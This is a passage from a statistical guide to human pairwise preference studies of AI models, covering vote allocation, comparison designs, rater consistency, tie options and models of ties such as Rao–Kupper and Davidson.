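By contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items. Pandita and colleagues also recommend more raters per item. The findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Several of the measures that Pandita and colleagues used compare a model's answers with the whole spread of human opinion on each item. One or two ratings aren't enough to estimate that spread, but an overall win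 rate doesn't require it.

Several votes per prompt also make sense when prompts are expensive. A professional task such as those in GDPval may take hours to write, while another vote costs much less. If a new prompt and its two outputs cost c times as much as a vote, the most efficient number of votes per prompt is about

K = √(cW/B)

where B is the variance of win rates between prompts and W is the average variance of votes within a prompt. In the example above, B is 0.04 and W is 0.21. If a prompt costs four times as much as a vote, K is about 4.6, so the organiser should collect four or five votes on each, preferably from different people.

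Concentrating votes on the kinds of prompt where the systems differ most helped little when Lee tested it by replaying existing votes. Lee used a first round to pick out the promising prompts, then used the remaining votes on those. On MT-Bench this raised the average chance of detecting a difference only from 6.7% to 8.1%, and on Arena it didn't help. A win rate on selected prompts also doesn't describe the original mix of tasks.

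### Which pairs to compare, and who should judge them

A round robin compares every system with every other, which takes k(k − 1)/2 pairs for k systems, or 45 for ten. Using one of the ten as a common baseline and comparing the rest with it takes only nine. An incomplete design uses only some of the possible pairs, but enough to keep all the systems connected. In a ring, for example, each system is compared with two neighbours.

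Comparing fewer pairs of systems doesn't necessarily make a study more efficient. Suppose ten closely matched systems share 9,000 decisive votes and the Bradley–Terry model holds, so indirect comparisons also count as evidence. For each design, the last column below shows how many direct votes between the two least precisely compared systems would give the same precision.

| Design | Pairs | Votes per pair | Equivalent direct votes |
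|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | 45 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Common baseline | 9 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Ring | 10 | 900 | 360 |

The baseline design needs as many votes as the round robin to compare a system with the baseline at a given precision, and twice as many to compare two other systems. It is convenient when new systems keep arriving, because each one only has to be compared with the baseline. The baseline should be close in quality to the systems under test. If they all beat it 90% of the time, estimating each score difference with the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many votes as it would if they were evenly matched with the baseline.

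Comparing every pair is impractical when there are hundreds of items. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, simulated 1,000 texts that differed in how biased their wording was. Comparing every pair would take 499,500 judgments, but with 12,000, the estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the true one. Pairing texts with similar scores worked better than pairing them at random, since the result of comparing unequal items is predictable and adds little information. The simulation used no human raters, and early scores can be wrong, so it is sensible to keep some random pairs.

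An incomplete design also makes raw win rates misleading, because one system may have been compared only with strong ones. Zouhar and colleagues count this as a disadvantage, since the final scores then depend on a statistical model instead of a simple average.

Raters need to be assigned as carefully as pairs. In simulations by Riley and colleagues, rankings were more repeatable when the same rater judged every system's translation of a document. When different raters judge different systems, one system can get more than its share of lenient raters. A pairwise vote removes this problem within each pair, because the same rater judges both outputs, but in a study of ten systems, one system can still get more raters who like long answers. Assigning all the pairs for a prompt to the same raters prevents that. Riley and colleagues also recommend equal workloads, so that one fast rater's preferences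 don't dominate the result.

Organisers can add a few pairs to check the raters. Repeating a pair later in the session shows how often a rater makes the same choice twice, and swapping the positions in the repeat shows whether the choice follows the output or the side of the screen. Pairs of identical outputs show whether a rater favours one side. In Zouhar and colleagues' translation study, which included duplicates, a rater's two scores for the same text differed by 8 to 14 points out of 100 on average. Organisers should leave the checking pairs out of the win rate and decide before the study what result would lead them to exclude a rater. Four or five repeated pairs are too few to judge one person, but pooled across all raters they give a useful estimate of consistency.

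### Related models need direct comparison

The calculations above rely on the Bradley–Terry rule that scores predict the result for every pair. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that this rule understates the differences between related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes on Arena, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%.

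To measure the effect across 1.8 million votes, the researchers added a multiplier to the model:

log [p / (1 − p)] = k(λᵢ − λⱼ)

The multiplier k was set to 1 for unrelated models and estimated for three kinds of related models: 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

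One explanation is that r, the correlation in Thurstone's formula, is higher for related models. Related models tend to write alike, so a voter who dislikes one model's style will probably dislike the other's. These shared reactions cancel out, and the remaining difference decides the vote more consistently. Bakshi and colleagues note that differences between voters could produce the same pattern, and Arena's data can't separate the two explanations.

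The estimate for versions is based on only 17 pairs, and it drops to about 1.2 when ties are kept. Newer votes from 2025 gave multipliers between 1.15 and 1.24, with wide intervals. Correcting for the effect moved no model on the leaderboard by more than 8 Elo points, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models.

This error matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. Across all related pairs, the log-odds that ordinary scores implied were about 9% too close to even. In simulations, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate between two related models to within 3 points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points however many the researchers added, because the error came from the scoring model. Direct comparison can also require fewer votes. By Lee's rule, detecting the 60.3% win rate that the scores implied for the two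 Llama models would take about 248 votes, while detecting their actual rate of 64.7% takes 122.

### How few votes can decide first place

Collecting many judgments doesn't guarantee a secure ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm that the top model changed.

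On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these models had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such an upset has more influence than an ordinary loss because it was very unlikely under the Bradley–Terry model. Changing the leader required removing 28 of 29,845 votes on a site that compares models on images, and 18 of 10,501 on one that compares web designs.

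The researchers chose these votes because removing them would affect the ranking most, so removing two random votes might not change it. The result mostly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. Readers could learn much the same from a confidence interval for the difference between the models' scores, although Huang and colleagues found that removing a few votes could also change rankings based on such intervals.

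MT-Bench was much more stable, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because it used expert raters and carefully written questions. But MT-Bench had only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would produce the same stability. When first place matters, organisers can collect more direct votes between the leading systems and report a tie for first if the interval for their difference still includes zero.

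## Should raters be allowed to call a tie?

A study that only needs to find the better of two systems can do without a tie option, as long as each system's outputs appear equally often in both positions. Allowing ties can reduce the number of votes needed when many pairs are close, and it shows how often raters see no real difference. But raters differ widely on when two outputs count as equal.

### What each format records

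The standards organisation ASTM allowed two formats in the 2012 edition of its method for paired preference tests. In the forced-choice format, people had to pick a sample, even if at random. In the other, the form had to include a "no preference" option, and analysts had to handle the data differently. Some studies offer separate "both good" and "both bad" options, or ask how much better one output is.

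| Format | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which output the rater picked | Whether the rater had any real preference |
| Single tie option | A pick, or no pick | Why the rater didn't pick |
| "Both good" and "both bad" | A pick, or a verdict on the quality of both outputs | Quality when the rater picks one, and slight preferences when the rater doesn't |
| Graded scale | A pick and how strong it was | Whether raters mean the same thing by "slightly better" |

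*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) lists several reasons why people decline to choose. The options may be too similar to tell apart, both may be poor, both may be attractive, or each may be better in a different respect. A single tie option combines all of these. Arena's "both are bad" button separates the poor pairs, but its "tie" button still covers the rest.

When votes split evenly, a graded scale can show whether raters had no real preference or disagreed. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, reanalysed a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five typewriter ribbons, using a seven-point scale from a strong preference for one ribbon to a strong preference for the other. Thirteen secretaries preferred ribbon 1, 13 preferred ribbon 5 and four were undecided. Of the 26 preferences, 19 were moderate or strong, so most of the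 secretaries cared which ribbon they used but disagreed about which was better. A forced choice could not have shown this, because the votes would also have split about evenly if nobody could tell the ribbons apart.

The strength of a graded vote is hard to turn into a number. In Agresti's simplest model, the steps on the scale are equal. Among secretaries with a mild preference between ribbons 3 and 4, the estimated odds of preferring ribbon 3 were 3.4 to 1, compared with 11.5 to 1 for moderate preferences and 38.9 to 1 for strong ones. When Agresti estimated the step sizes from the data, the odds became 8.1, 12.4 and 25.9 to 1. Both versions fitted about equally well, so 300 judgments weren't enough to determine how much more a "strong" preference should count than a "mild" one.

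### What undecided raters do when they have to choose

The usual argument for forced choice is that people who feel undecided may still lean slightly one way, and slight leanings add up over many votes. Forced choice also stops raters from using the tie button to avoid hard comparisons.

Thurstone's model shows how informative these leanings are. Suppose A would win 60% of forced choices, and raters call a tie whenever the perceived difference is within half a standard deviation of zero. About 40% of votes then go to A, 23% to B and 37% to neither. If the undecided raters had to choose, they would favour A by only about 53 to 47. Their votes contain some information, but including them lowers A's win rate among decisive votes from 64% to 60%.

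Under Lee's rule, the study needs about 210 comparisons (counting ties) with the tie option and 263 without it. The tie option no longer reduces the number of comparisons if raters call ties too freely. If they called a tie whenever the difference was within one and a half standard deviations, 85% of votes would be ties and the study would need about 350 comparisons.

*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports a similar trade-off in simulations that counted each tie as half a vote for each side. Allowing ties narrowed the confidence intervals but made the estimated differences too small. In the example above, splitting the ties gives A 58.8% instead of 60%. The guide therefore advises against offering a "no preference" option when using its software, which can't model ties, though other statistical models can.

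These calculations assume that raters who have to choose follow their slight leaning. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, argue that undecided raters guess, and may do so out of habit, such as by picking whatever came first. If every undecided rater in the example picked the output on the left, A would win 77% of votes when it was on the left and 40% when it was on the right. Showing A equally often on each side would bring the average back to about 59%, but more than a third of the votes would not reflect quality. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana recommend adding a third response for indecision, as Fechner did in the nineteenth century.

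Other evidence suggests that people don't simply guess. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compares two explanations for biased choices in a visual task. In one, people guess when the evidence falls within a zone of uncertainty. In the other, they always have some leaning, but need less evidence for one answer than for the other. The second explanation fitted better in 18 of 19 sets of biased choices, and in all 19 when compared with a simpler version of the guessing model. Raters who fit either explanation can produce an order effect, but only those who fit the second add some information about quality with every forced vote.

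McElfresh and colleagues tested the two formats on comparable groups of people. Participants read about two patients who needed a kidney and decided which should get the only one available. Sixty people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could also "flip a coin". Everyone answered the same 15 questions.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | not offered |
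| Coin flip allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The more popular patient got 83.4% of the votes when people had to choose. In the group that could choose a coin flip instead, that patient got 88.7% with the coin flips dropped and 77.3% with them split equally. Neither method reproduced the forced result, and McElfresh and colleagues rejected both. If the two groups had similar views, about 71% of the people who chose the coin flip would have picked the more popular patient when forced to choose, a much stronger leaning than the 53% in the earlier example.

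The experiment supports forced choice, though its significance tests treated 15 answers from one person as independent. People can also choose a coin flip because they have a preference but don't want responsibility for the decision. People comparing two chatbot answers have less reason to avoid responsibility, so any preferences behind their ties may be weaker.

There is little direct evidence about how a tie option affects raters' effort. Tired raters may be tempted to call ties instead of choosing, but having to choose every time may also tire them. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) gave crowdworkers a "not sure" option because earlier tests of image compression had found that it reduced stress and fatigue.

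### Preferences between identical samples

To find out what people do when there is no difference between the options, taste researchers can serve them two samples of the same product, known as a placebo pair, and ask which one they prefer.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave tests of this kind to more than 2,000 people. When both samples were the same potato crisps and the form had one "no preference" option, only about 30% of people chose it. The other 70% stated a preference. Moving the option elsewhere on the form made no significant difference.

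Two crisps from the same batch may differ slightly, but the result isn't limited to crisps. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) also served orange juice and chocolate chip cookies, and found that most people reported false preferences. One explanation is that being asked which sample they prefer leads people to assume the samples differ.

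The response options affect how many people decline to pick a winner. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three ways to express no preference, as many as 60% of people used them. Two of Arena's four buttons are for voters who don't pick a winner, so the page's design may account for part of its 35.7% share of undecided votes.

Kim and colleagues compared a direct question about preference, a nine-point liking scale, and a six-point scale that combined liking with willingness to buy. Equal scores on a scale counted as no preference. The scales produced slightly fewer false preferences than the direct question, and the six-point scale produced the fewest. The researchers attributed the six-point scale's result to its fewer categories, which make equal scores more likely, rather than to any change in how people judged the samples.

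False preferences don't necessarily favour one position. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) gave pairs of grapefruit juice samples to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people. Three of the six pairs contained identical samples. They found no clear tendency to pick the first sample or the one with the higher code number. In a test like that, false preferences add noise without favouring either product.

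Researchers use placebo pairs, which are pairs of identical samples, as a baseline for other results. The expected pattern of responses to these pairs is called the identicality norm. Suppose 35% of people prefer one identical sample, 35% prefer the other and 30% have no preference. Among 200 people, that would be 70, 70 and 60 responses. A test of two different recipes then gives 85 votes to each recipe and 30 to "no preference".

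The win rate is exactly 50%, but only half as many people as expected had no preference. The chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected counts after dividing each by the expected count, is

(85 − 70)²/70 + (85 − 70)²/70 + (30 − 60)²/60 = 21.4

With three possible responses, a test statistic above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. The two recipes are therefore probably not interchangeable. The most likely explanation is that two groups of people have opposite tastes, which a forced choice would not have revealed.

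In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) warn that this kind of test gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. If the norm in the example came from a separate group of only 200 people, a test that allows for the uncertainty in both groups would give 12.9 instead of 21.4. The result would still be significant, but a smaller difference might not be.

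Placebo pairs can also identify people who avoid the "no preference" option. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe removing these people from the analysis, but according to *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, this often leaves only 20–35% of the sample. Unusual instructions and questions, designed to counter the expectation that people should have a preference, kept 80–90%. Changing the instructions therefore seems better than discarding most of the raters.

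One test may also be too little evidence to exclude somebody. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2018) had 90 people use three test methods to compare ordinary crisps with lightly salted ones, and a fruit drink containing 8% sugar with one containing 7%. The group preferred the saltier crisps and the sweeter drink under every method, but individuals often changed their answers between methods, including people who had been consistent within one.

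Placebo pairs are harder to use with AI outputs, because raters can see that two copies of a paragraph are identical and nearly all would call a tie. Organisers could instead pair two separate answers from the same model. Individual answers would differ in quality, but neither side would have an advantage on average, so the tie rate would give a baseline for comparing two models. Identical copies are more useful for sound or images, where raters can't easily tell that they are the same.

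### How readily raters call a tie

Any baseline has to come from the same rater pool as the main study, because groups differ in how often they use the tie option. Hasegawa and colleagues found that Americans chose "no preference" for 24% of the identical pairs and Japanese participants for only 9%. Jeon and colleagues found that Koreans used the option less than Americans. *"Liking" and "Take Away" Preferences for Mexican Consumers* (Calderón, Angulo and colleagues, 2015) found that Mexicans used it less than Thais, even when the test procedure was matched as closely as possible.

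Experts with similar training also differ in how often they call ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting make 45,900 comparisons on qualities such as composition and brush technique, with ties allowed. The specialists' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Some of that range may come from the paintings, since the specialists worked in three panels of five and each panel judged a different type. But all five members of a panel judged the same pairs, so the paintings can't explain any differences within a panel.

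The specialists who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. These specialists could also have called more ties because they found the differences harder to see. Forcing them to choose would recover useful votes in the first case, but mostly add noise in the second.

Ties can account for most of the disagreement between raters. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers from six AI models. The analysis left out one annotator who agreed less with the others. The remaining five agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a decisive vote. When two annotators both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa (which also corrects for chance agreement)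 of 0.68.

Thurstone's model can explain this pattern even if the raters have the same taste. When two raters get the same impression of a pair, the one who needs a larger difference before choosing may call a tie while the other votes. In the earlier example, a rater with a threshold of half a standard deviation calls a tie 37% of the time, and a rater with a threshold of a full standard deviation does so 67% of the time.

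Organisers can narrow these differences by defining a tie in the instructions and giving a few worked examples. "Call a tie if you would be equally happy to receive either answer" sets a clearer standard than an unexplained button. Organisers should also publish each rater's tie rate, since an average of 20% could mean that everyone calls some ties or that a few people call nearly all of them.

### Why "both are bad" changes over time

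A "both are bad" option adds a second threshold, for how good an answer has to be. In Chen and colleagues' account of Arena, a voter rejects both answers if neither is good enough. The rejection rate for the same two models can therefore rise if voters raise their standard, if they look more closely and notice more faults, or if the answers get worse, perhaps because the prompts are harder.

Chen and colleagues found that the rejection rate rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of decisive votes fell by almost as much. The share of ties showed no reliable change (−0.09 points a month, standard error 0.22). The rejection rate rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

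The stronger model's share of decisive votes held steady in 2024 even though rejections rose by about 14 points. The 95% interval for the change in its share was −1.9 to 1.9 points. Stricter standards alone could have changed the share. If voters had mostly started rejecting pairs in which the weaker model used to win, the stronger model's share of the remaining votes would have risen.

Chen and colleagues tested other explanations for the rise in rejections, including harder questions, changes in how companies ran the models, and changes to Arena's voting page. Rejections still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with a single question and answer, and the rise was 1.16 points for models whose answers stayed the same length. The rate also rose by 1.03 points a month between the developers' 56 changes to the voting page.

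A change in who was voting doesn't explain the rise either. When the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart, rejections of both answers increased by 2.30 points a month. New voters also became stricter, with the share rejecting both answers on their first recorded vote rising by 1.25 points a month. Seeing a strong model in the previous battle didn't make voters stricter, so the cause seems to be a gradual change rather than an immediate contrast with that battle.

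The most likely explanation is that people came to expect more as AI models improved. The evidence for this is indirect, because the average strength of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line over time, and many other things may have too. The log also identifies voters by network address, which several people can share, and it doesn't show whether voters raised their standards or read more closely.

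Whatever the cause, the raw rejection rate is a poor measure of progress. It barely changed between May 2023 (19.4%) and August 2024 (20.6%), even though Chen and colleagues' ratings imply that an average model from the end of that period would score about 78% against one from the beginning, counting ties as half a win.

The drift can also affect win rates if analysts count a rejection as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes, which make up 64% of the total. Counting the rest as half-wins gives it a win rate of 60.7%. If more rejections reduce the decisive share to 54%, its win rate falls to 59.0%, even though it still wins two-thirds of decisive votes.

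Keeping some unchanged models in the evaluation lets researchers correct for the drift. Chen and colleagues tried this on 18 models with many votes. For each model, they measured how rejections changed on pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. The average rise in rejections fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Without the correction, 17 of the 18 models would have seemed to be getting worse. The uncorrected figure is still useful to a company that wants to know whether its customers are satisfied today, since their needs may have grown.

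For new studies, Chen and colleagues suggest asking raters to choose one answer and to judge separately whether each is acceptable. The forced choice records a preference even when both answers are bad, and the acceptability judgments show whether the preferred answer was any good. This takes raters longer, and their standards for acceptability will still drift, but the drift no longer removes votes from the comparison. Organisers who also want to measure indecision can let raters call a tie and then ask which answer they would pick if they had to.

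## What does a tie mean, and how should it be counted?

If raters can call ties, the organiser has to decide how to count them, and that decision can change a win rate by ten points or more. Suppose raters compare systems A and B 100 times. A wins 45 comparisons, B wins 30, and 25 are ties.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 45% | 30% |
| Drop the ties | 60% | 40% |
| Half a vote to each side | 57.5% | 42.5% |
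| Wins or ties | 70% | 55% |

"Wins or ties" counts each tie for both systems, so the two systems' figures add up to 125%, and B scores above 50% even though it lost. If the organiser publishes the three raw counts, readers can calculate all four versions.

### Dropping ties or splitting them

Dropping ties gives A a larger win rate than splitting them, but the evidence that raters prefer A is equally strong either way. Without the ties, A leads by 15 votes out of 75. If raters were evenly split, chance would give that lead a standard deviation of √75, or 8.66, so the test statistic is

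z = 15 / 8.66 = 1.73

With half votes, a win for A counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The average is 0.575, which is 0.075 above an even split. Under an even split, each decisive vote lies 0.5 from the average and each tie lies exactly on it. The variance of a vote is therefore 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, the standard error is √(0.1875/100) = 0.0433, and

z = 0.075 / 0.0433 = 1.73

Splitting the ties shrinks A's lead and its standard error by the same factor, so the p-value should stay at 0.083. Analysts who split the ties but mistakenly use the standard error for 100 decisive votes, which is 0.05, get z = 1.5 and a p-value of 0.134.

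Lee measured preference margins on Chatbot Arena under three rules for ties. For a pair at the tenth percentile, where only a tenth of pairs are closer, the margin was 0.133 with ties dropped, 0.105 with ties counted as half votes, and 0.093 with every tie counted against the same model. With the correct variance, a study needs the same number of comparisons whether it drops ties or counts them as half votes. Lee concluded that half votes increase the number needed, but that calculation puts the smaller margin into a formula that uses the variance of decisive votes. Counting every tie against one model does change the result, and in the example it would turn A's lead into a 45% to 55% loss.

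Whether ties are dropped or split matters more for leaderboard scores. Chiang and colleagues counted each tie as half a win and half a loss when they fitted the Bradley–Terry model to Arena votes. In the example, that puts A about 53 Elo points ahead, compared with 70 when ties are dropped. If all pairs tie about equally often, all the gaps shrink and the ranking hardly changes. If one system happens to get easier questions and ties more often, counting ties as half votes pulls its score towards those of its opponents.

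### Two models of a tie

Statisticians have also extended the Bradley–Terry model to predict ties. The two best-known versions are based on different ideas of what a tie is. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets out both derivations.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that raters can't perceive very small differences. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater perceives the true difference in scores, λA − λB, plus random variation that follows a logistic curve. Rao and Kupper added a threshold η. The rater votes for A if the perceived difference is above η, votes for B if it is below −η, and calls a tie if it falls between them. The probability of a vote for A is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability with η subtracted from A's lead. Writing π for the strength of each system, as before, and ν for the exponential of η,

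P(A wins) = πA / (πA + νπB)

P(B wins) = πB / (νπA + πB)

and the rest of the probability goes to ties:

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)πAπB / [(πA + νπB)(νπA + πB)]

If ν is 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Davidson (1970) began with a rule about choices, the choice axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce. It requires the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal πA/πB whether or not raters can call a tie. Davidson then made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. The geometric mean is largest when the systems are evenly matched and falls towards zero as one of them comes to dominate. Since the three probabilities have to add up to 1, the result is

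P(A wins) = πA / (πA + πB + ν√(πAπB))

P(tie) = ν√(πAπB) / (πA + πB + ν√(πAπB))

Here ν sets how common ties are, and a value of zero gives the Bradley–Terry model.

Both models can be fitted to the example by hand. For Davidson's, the ratio of strengths is the ratio of wins, 45/30 = 1.5, and ν is 25/√(45 × 30) = 0.68. For Rao and Kupper's, the odds of A winning rather than not winning are 45/55, which must equal πA/(νπB). The odds for B are 30/70, which must equal πB/(νπA). Dividing one equation by the other removes ν:

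πA/πB = √[(45/55) × (70/30)] = 1.38

Multiplying them removes the strengths and gives ν = 1.69.

| | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of strengths, πA/πB | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| A's win rate if raters could not call ties | 58% | 60% |
| How the 25 ties would then split | 13 to 12 | 15 to 10 |

The models differ in how they assume raters who called a tie would vote if they had to choose. In Rao and Kupper's model, those raters perceived almost no difference, so their votes would split nearly evenly and lower A's win rate. In Davidson's model, they would favour A as strongly as the other raters did, so removing the tie option leaves the 60% unchanged. For a single pair, Davidson's estimate therefore always equals the one from dropping the ties. Rao and Kupper's estimate also depends on the number of ties, and would be 56% if there had been 100 ties instead of 25.

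The kidney experiment by McElfresh and colleagues gives a rough test of two models of ties. Fitted to the votes of the group that could flip a coin, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that the more popular patient would win 81.4% of forced choices, and Davidson's predicts 88.7%. The group that had to choose picked that patient 83.4% of the time, which is closer to Rao and Kupper's prediction, although this calculation pools 15 questions that had different levels of agreement.

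Votes on a single pair can't show which model is right, because both models fit them exactly. Each model has two adjustable numbers, and the three vote shares contain only two independent pieces of information because they must add up to 100%. Votes on several pairs can distinguish the models if some pairs are more closely matched than others. With the example's values of ν, both models predict ties in about 25% of comparisons between evenly matched systems. When one system takes 90% of the decisive votes, Rao and Kupper's model predicts ties in 13% of comparisons and Davidson's predicts 17%.

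With a threshold, A can tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) count this pattern as an inconsistency, along with cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They discard sets of comparisons that contain too many of either. Under Rao and Kupper's model, however, three closely spaced systems should often produce the pattern with ties, so this filter may remove sound votes.

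### Graded votes

The same two approaches extend to scales with more than three answers, such as "much better", "slightly better" and "about the same". Agresti describes a model for each. Number the answers from 1 for "B is much better" to 5 for "A is much better", and let Y be the rater's answer. The cumulative model sets a series of thresholds α along the perceived difference:

log [P(Y ≤ j) / P(Y > j)] = αⱼ − (λA − λB)

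With only two possible answers this is the Bradley–Terry model, and with three it is Rao and Kupper's.

The other model compares each answer with the next one on the scale:

log [P(Y = j) / P(Y = j + 1)] = αⱼ − (λA − λB)

With three possible answers (win, tie or loss), the adjacent-categories logit model has the same form as Davidson's model. As A improves, the log-odds of a win over a tie and of a tie over a loss rise by the same amount, which makes the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the win and loss probabilities. With five answers, the odds that a "much better" vote goes to A are the square of the odds that a "slightly better" vote does.

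Grades can strengthen or weaken a result. Suppose 25 of A's 45 wins are "much better" and 20 are "slightly better", while 8 of B's 30 wins are "much better" and 22 are "slightly better". If a strong vote counts as 2 and a mild one as 1, A leads by 70 to 38. If each vote were equally likely to go to A or B, the standard deviation of the lead would be the square root of the sum of the squared scores, √(33 × 4 + 42 × 1) = 13.2, so z rises from 1.73 to 2.43. But if only 10 of A's wins were strong and 18 of B's were, the lead would be 55 to 48 and z would fall to 0.56. The raters who preferred B would then have had stronger preferences on average, which an ordinary win rate doesn't measure.

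These figures depend on counting a strong vote as twice a mild one, and the typewriter ribbon experiment couldn't establish the right ratio. The choice between the two models mattered less in that experiment, because both fitted the data well and ranked all five ribbons in the same order.

An analysis of graded votes also needs to account for several votes coming from the same person. In another of Agresti's examples, 53 students each compared Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in pairs on a five-point scale. When Agresti treated the judgments as independent, the test statistic for any difference between the three drinks was 7.79, above the usual cut-off of 5.99. It fell to 3.41 when the analysis allowed for each student having made three judgments.

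### When some pairs tie more than others

Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's both use the same tie parameter ν for every pair, so two pairs with the same difference in strength must have the same tie rate. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* that this assumption fits Chatbot Arena data badly. They used 1.37 million votes on 129 chatbots, and 20.4% of the votes were ties.

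Giving each of the 3,455 pairs its own tie parameter would fit perfectly but would mostly memorise chance variation. Ameli and colleagues' factored model is a compromise. It gives each chatbot a short list of numbers, g, and builds each pair's tie parameter from the two lists:

log νᵢⱼ = gᵢ · φⱼ + gⱼ · φᵢ

The lists φ are fixed in advance, and each dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The model estimates ten tie values per chatbot from the votes, 1,290 in total. These values show which pairs tie unusually often but don't explain why they do.

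The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair, with more weight given to heavily sampled pairs. The researchers fitted the models to 90% of the data and tested them on the remaining 10%.

| Rao–Kupper version | Error on all the data, after fitting to it | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| One tie parameter | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| 10 numbers per chatbot | 23.1 | 32.1 |
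| 20 numbers per chatbot | 16.8 | 66.4 |

Using ten numbers per chatbot halves the error on held-out data, which is good evidence that tie rates vary between pairs for reasons other than the difference in strength. Using twenty fits the original votes better, but the gain on new data disappears because the extra numbers mostly fit chance variation in those votes. The researchers report reducing errors by two orders of magnitude, but they measured this on the data they fitted, so the held-out results are a better guide.

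The improvement also makes little difference to predictions of individual votes or to rankings. The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the votes people cast rose from 36.4% with one tie parameter to 36.6% with 20 numbers per chatbot. Across 30 versions of the models, including some that ignored ties, any two rankings put at least 98% of chatbot pairs in the same order. An organiser who only needs a ranking can therefore use a simple rule for ties. The factored model is useful for predicting how often two particular systems will tie.

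### Do ties mean that two systems are close?

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both assume that ties become more common as two systems get closer in quality. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this for chatbots. They argue that ties depend mostly on the question, since both chatbots get a very easy question right and may give the same answer to a question with only one correct answer.

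They first tested rating systems such as Elo, which update after each vote. Elo adds K × (result − expected result) to a system's rating, where K sets the size of the step and a tie counts as a result of 0.5. If A is 70 points ahead of B, its expected result is 0.6. With K at 32, a tie lowers A's rating by 3.2 points and raises B's by the same amount, so every tie brings the ratings closer together.

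Tang and colleagues replayed three sets of public votes in order: 106,000 comparisons of text models, 24,000 of models that search the web, and 30,000 of models that interpret images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were draws. Before each vote, they used the current ratings to predict a win, a loss or a draw, choosing a draw if the expected results were close enough. They then updated the ratings. In one version, they did not update the ratings after draws but still included draws when testing the predictions.

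Ignoring draws improved accuracy for all four rating systems tested. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for the chess system Glicko-2, and 0.5% for TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for matching players on Xbox Live. Dropping the same number of votes at random didn't help, so the gain came from leaving out draws in particular.

The gains from ignoring ties were small in absolute terms. Bradley–Terry's accuracy on the search battles, for example, rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. The gains show that treating a tie as half a win is a poor way to update ratings, but ties may still contain information about quality. TrueSkill, which already uses a threshold for draws much like Rao and Kupper's, gained the least.

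In the second test, GPT-4.1 graded the questions in 3,000 battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions graded 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those graded 0 for subjectivity. Most other grades made no reliable difference, although the most subjective questions produced fewer draws.

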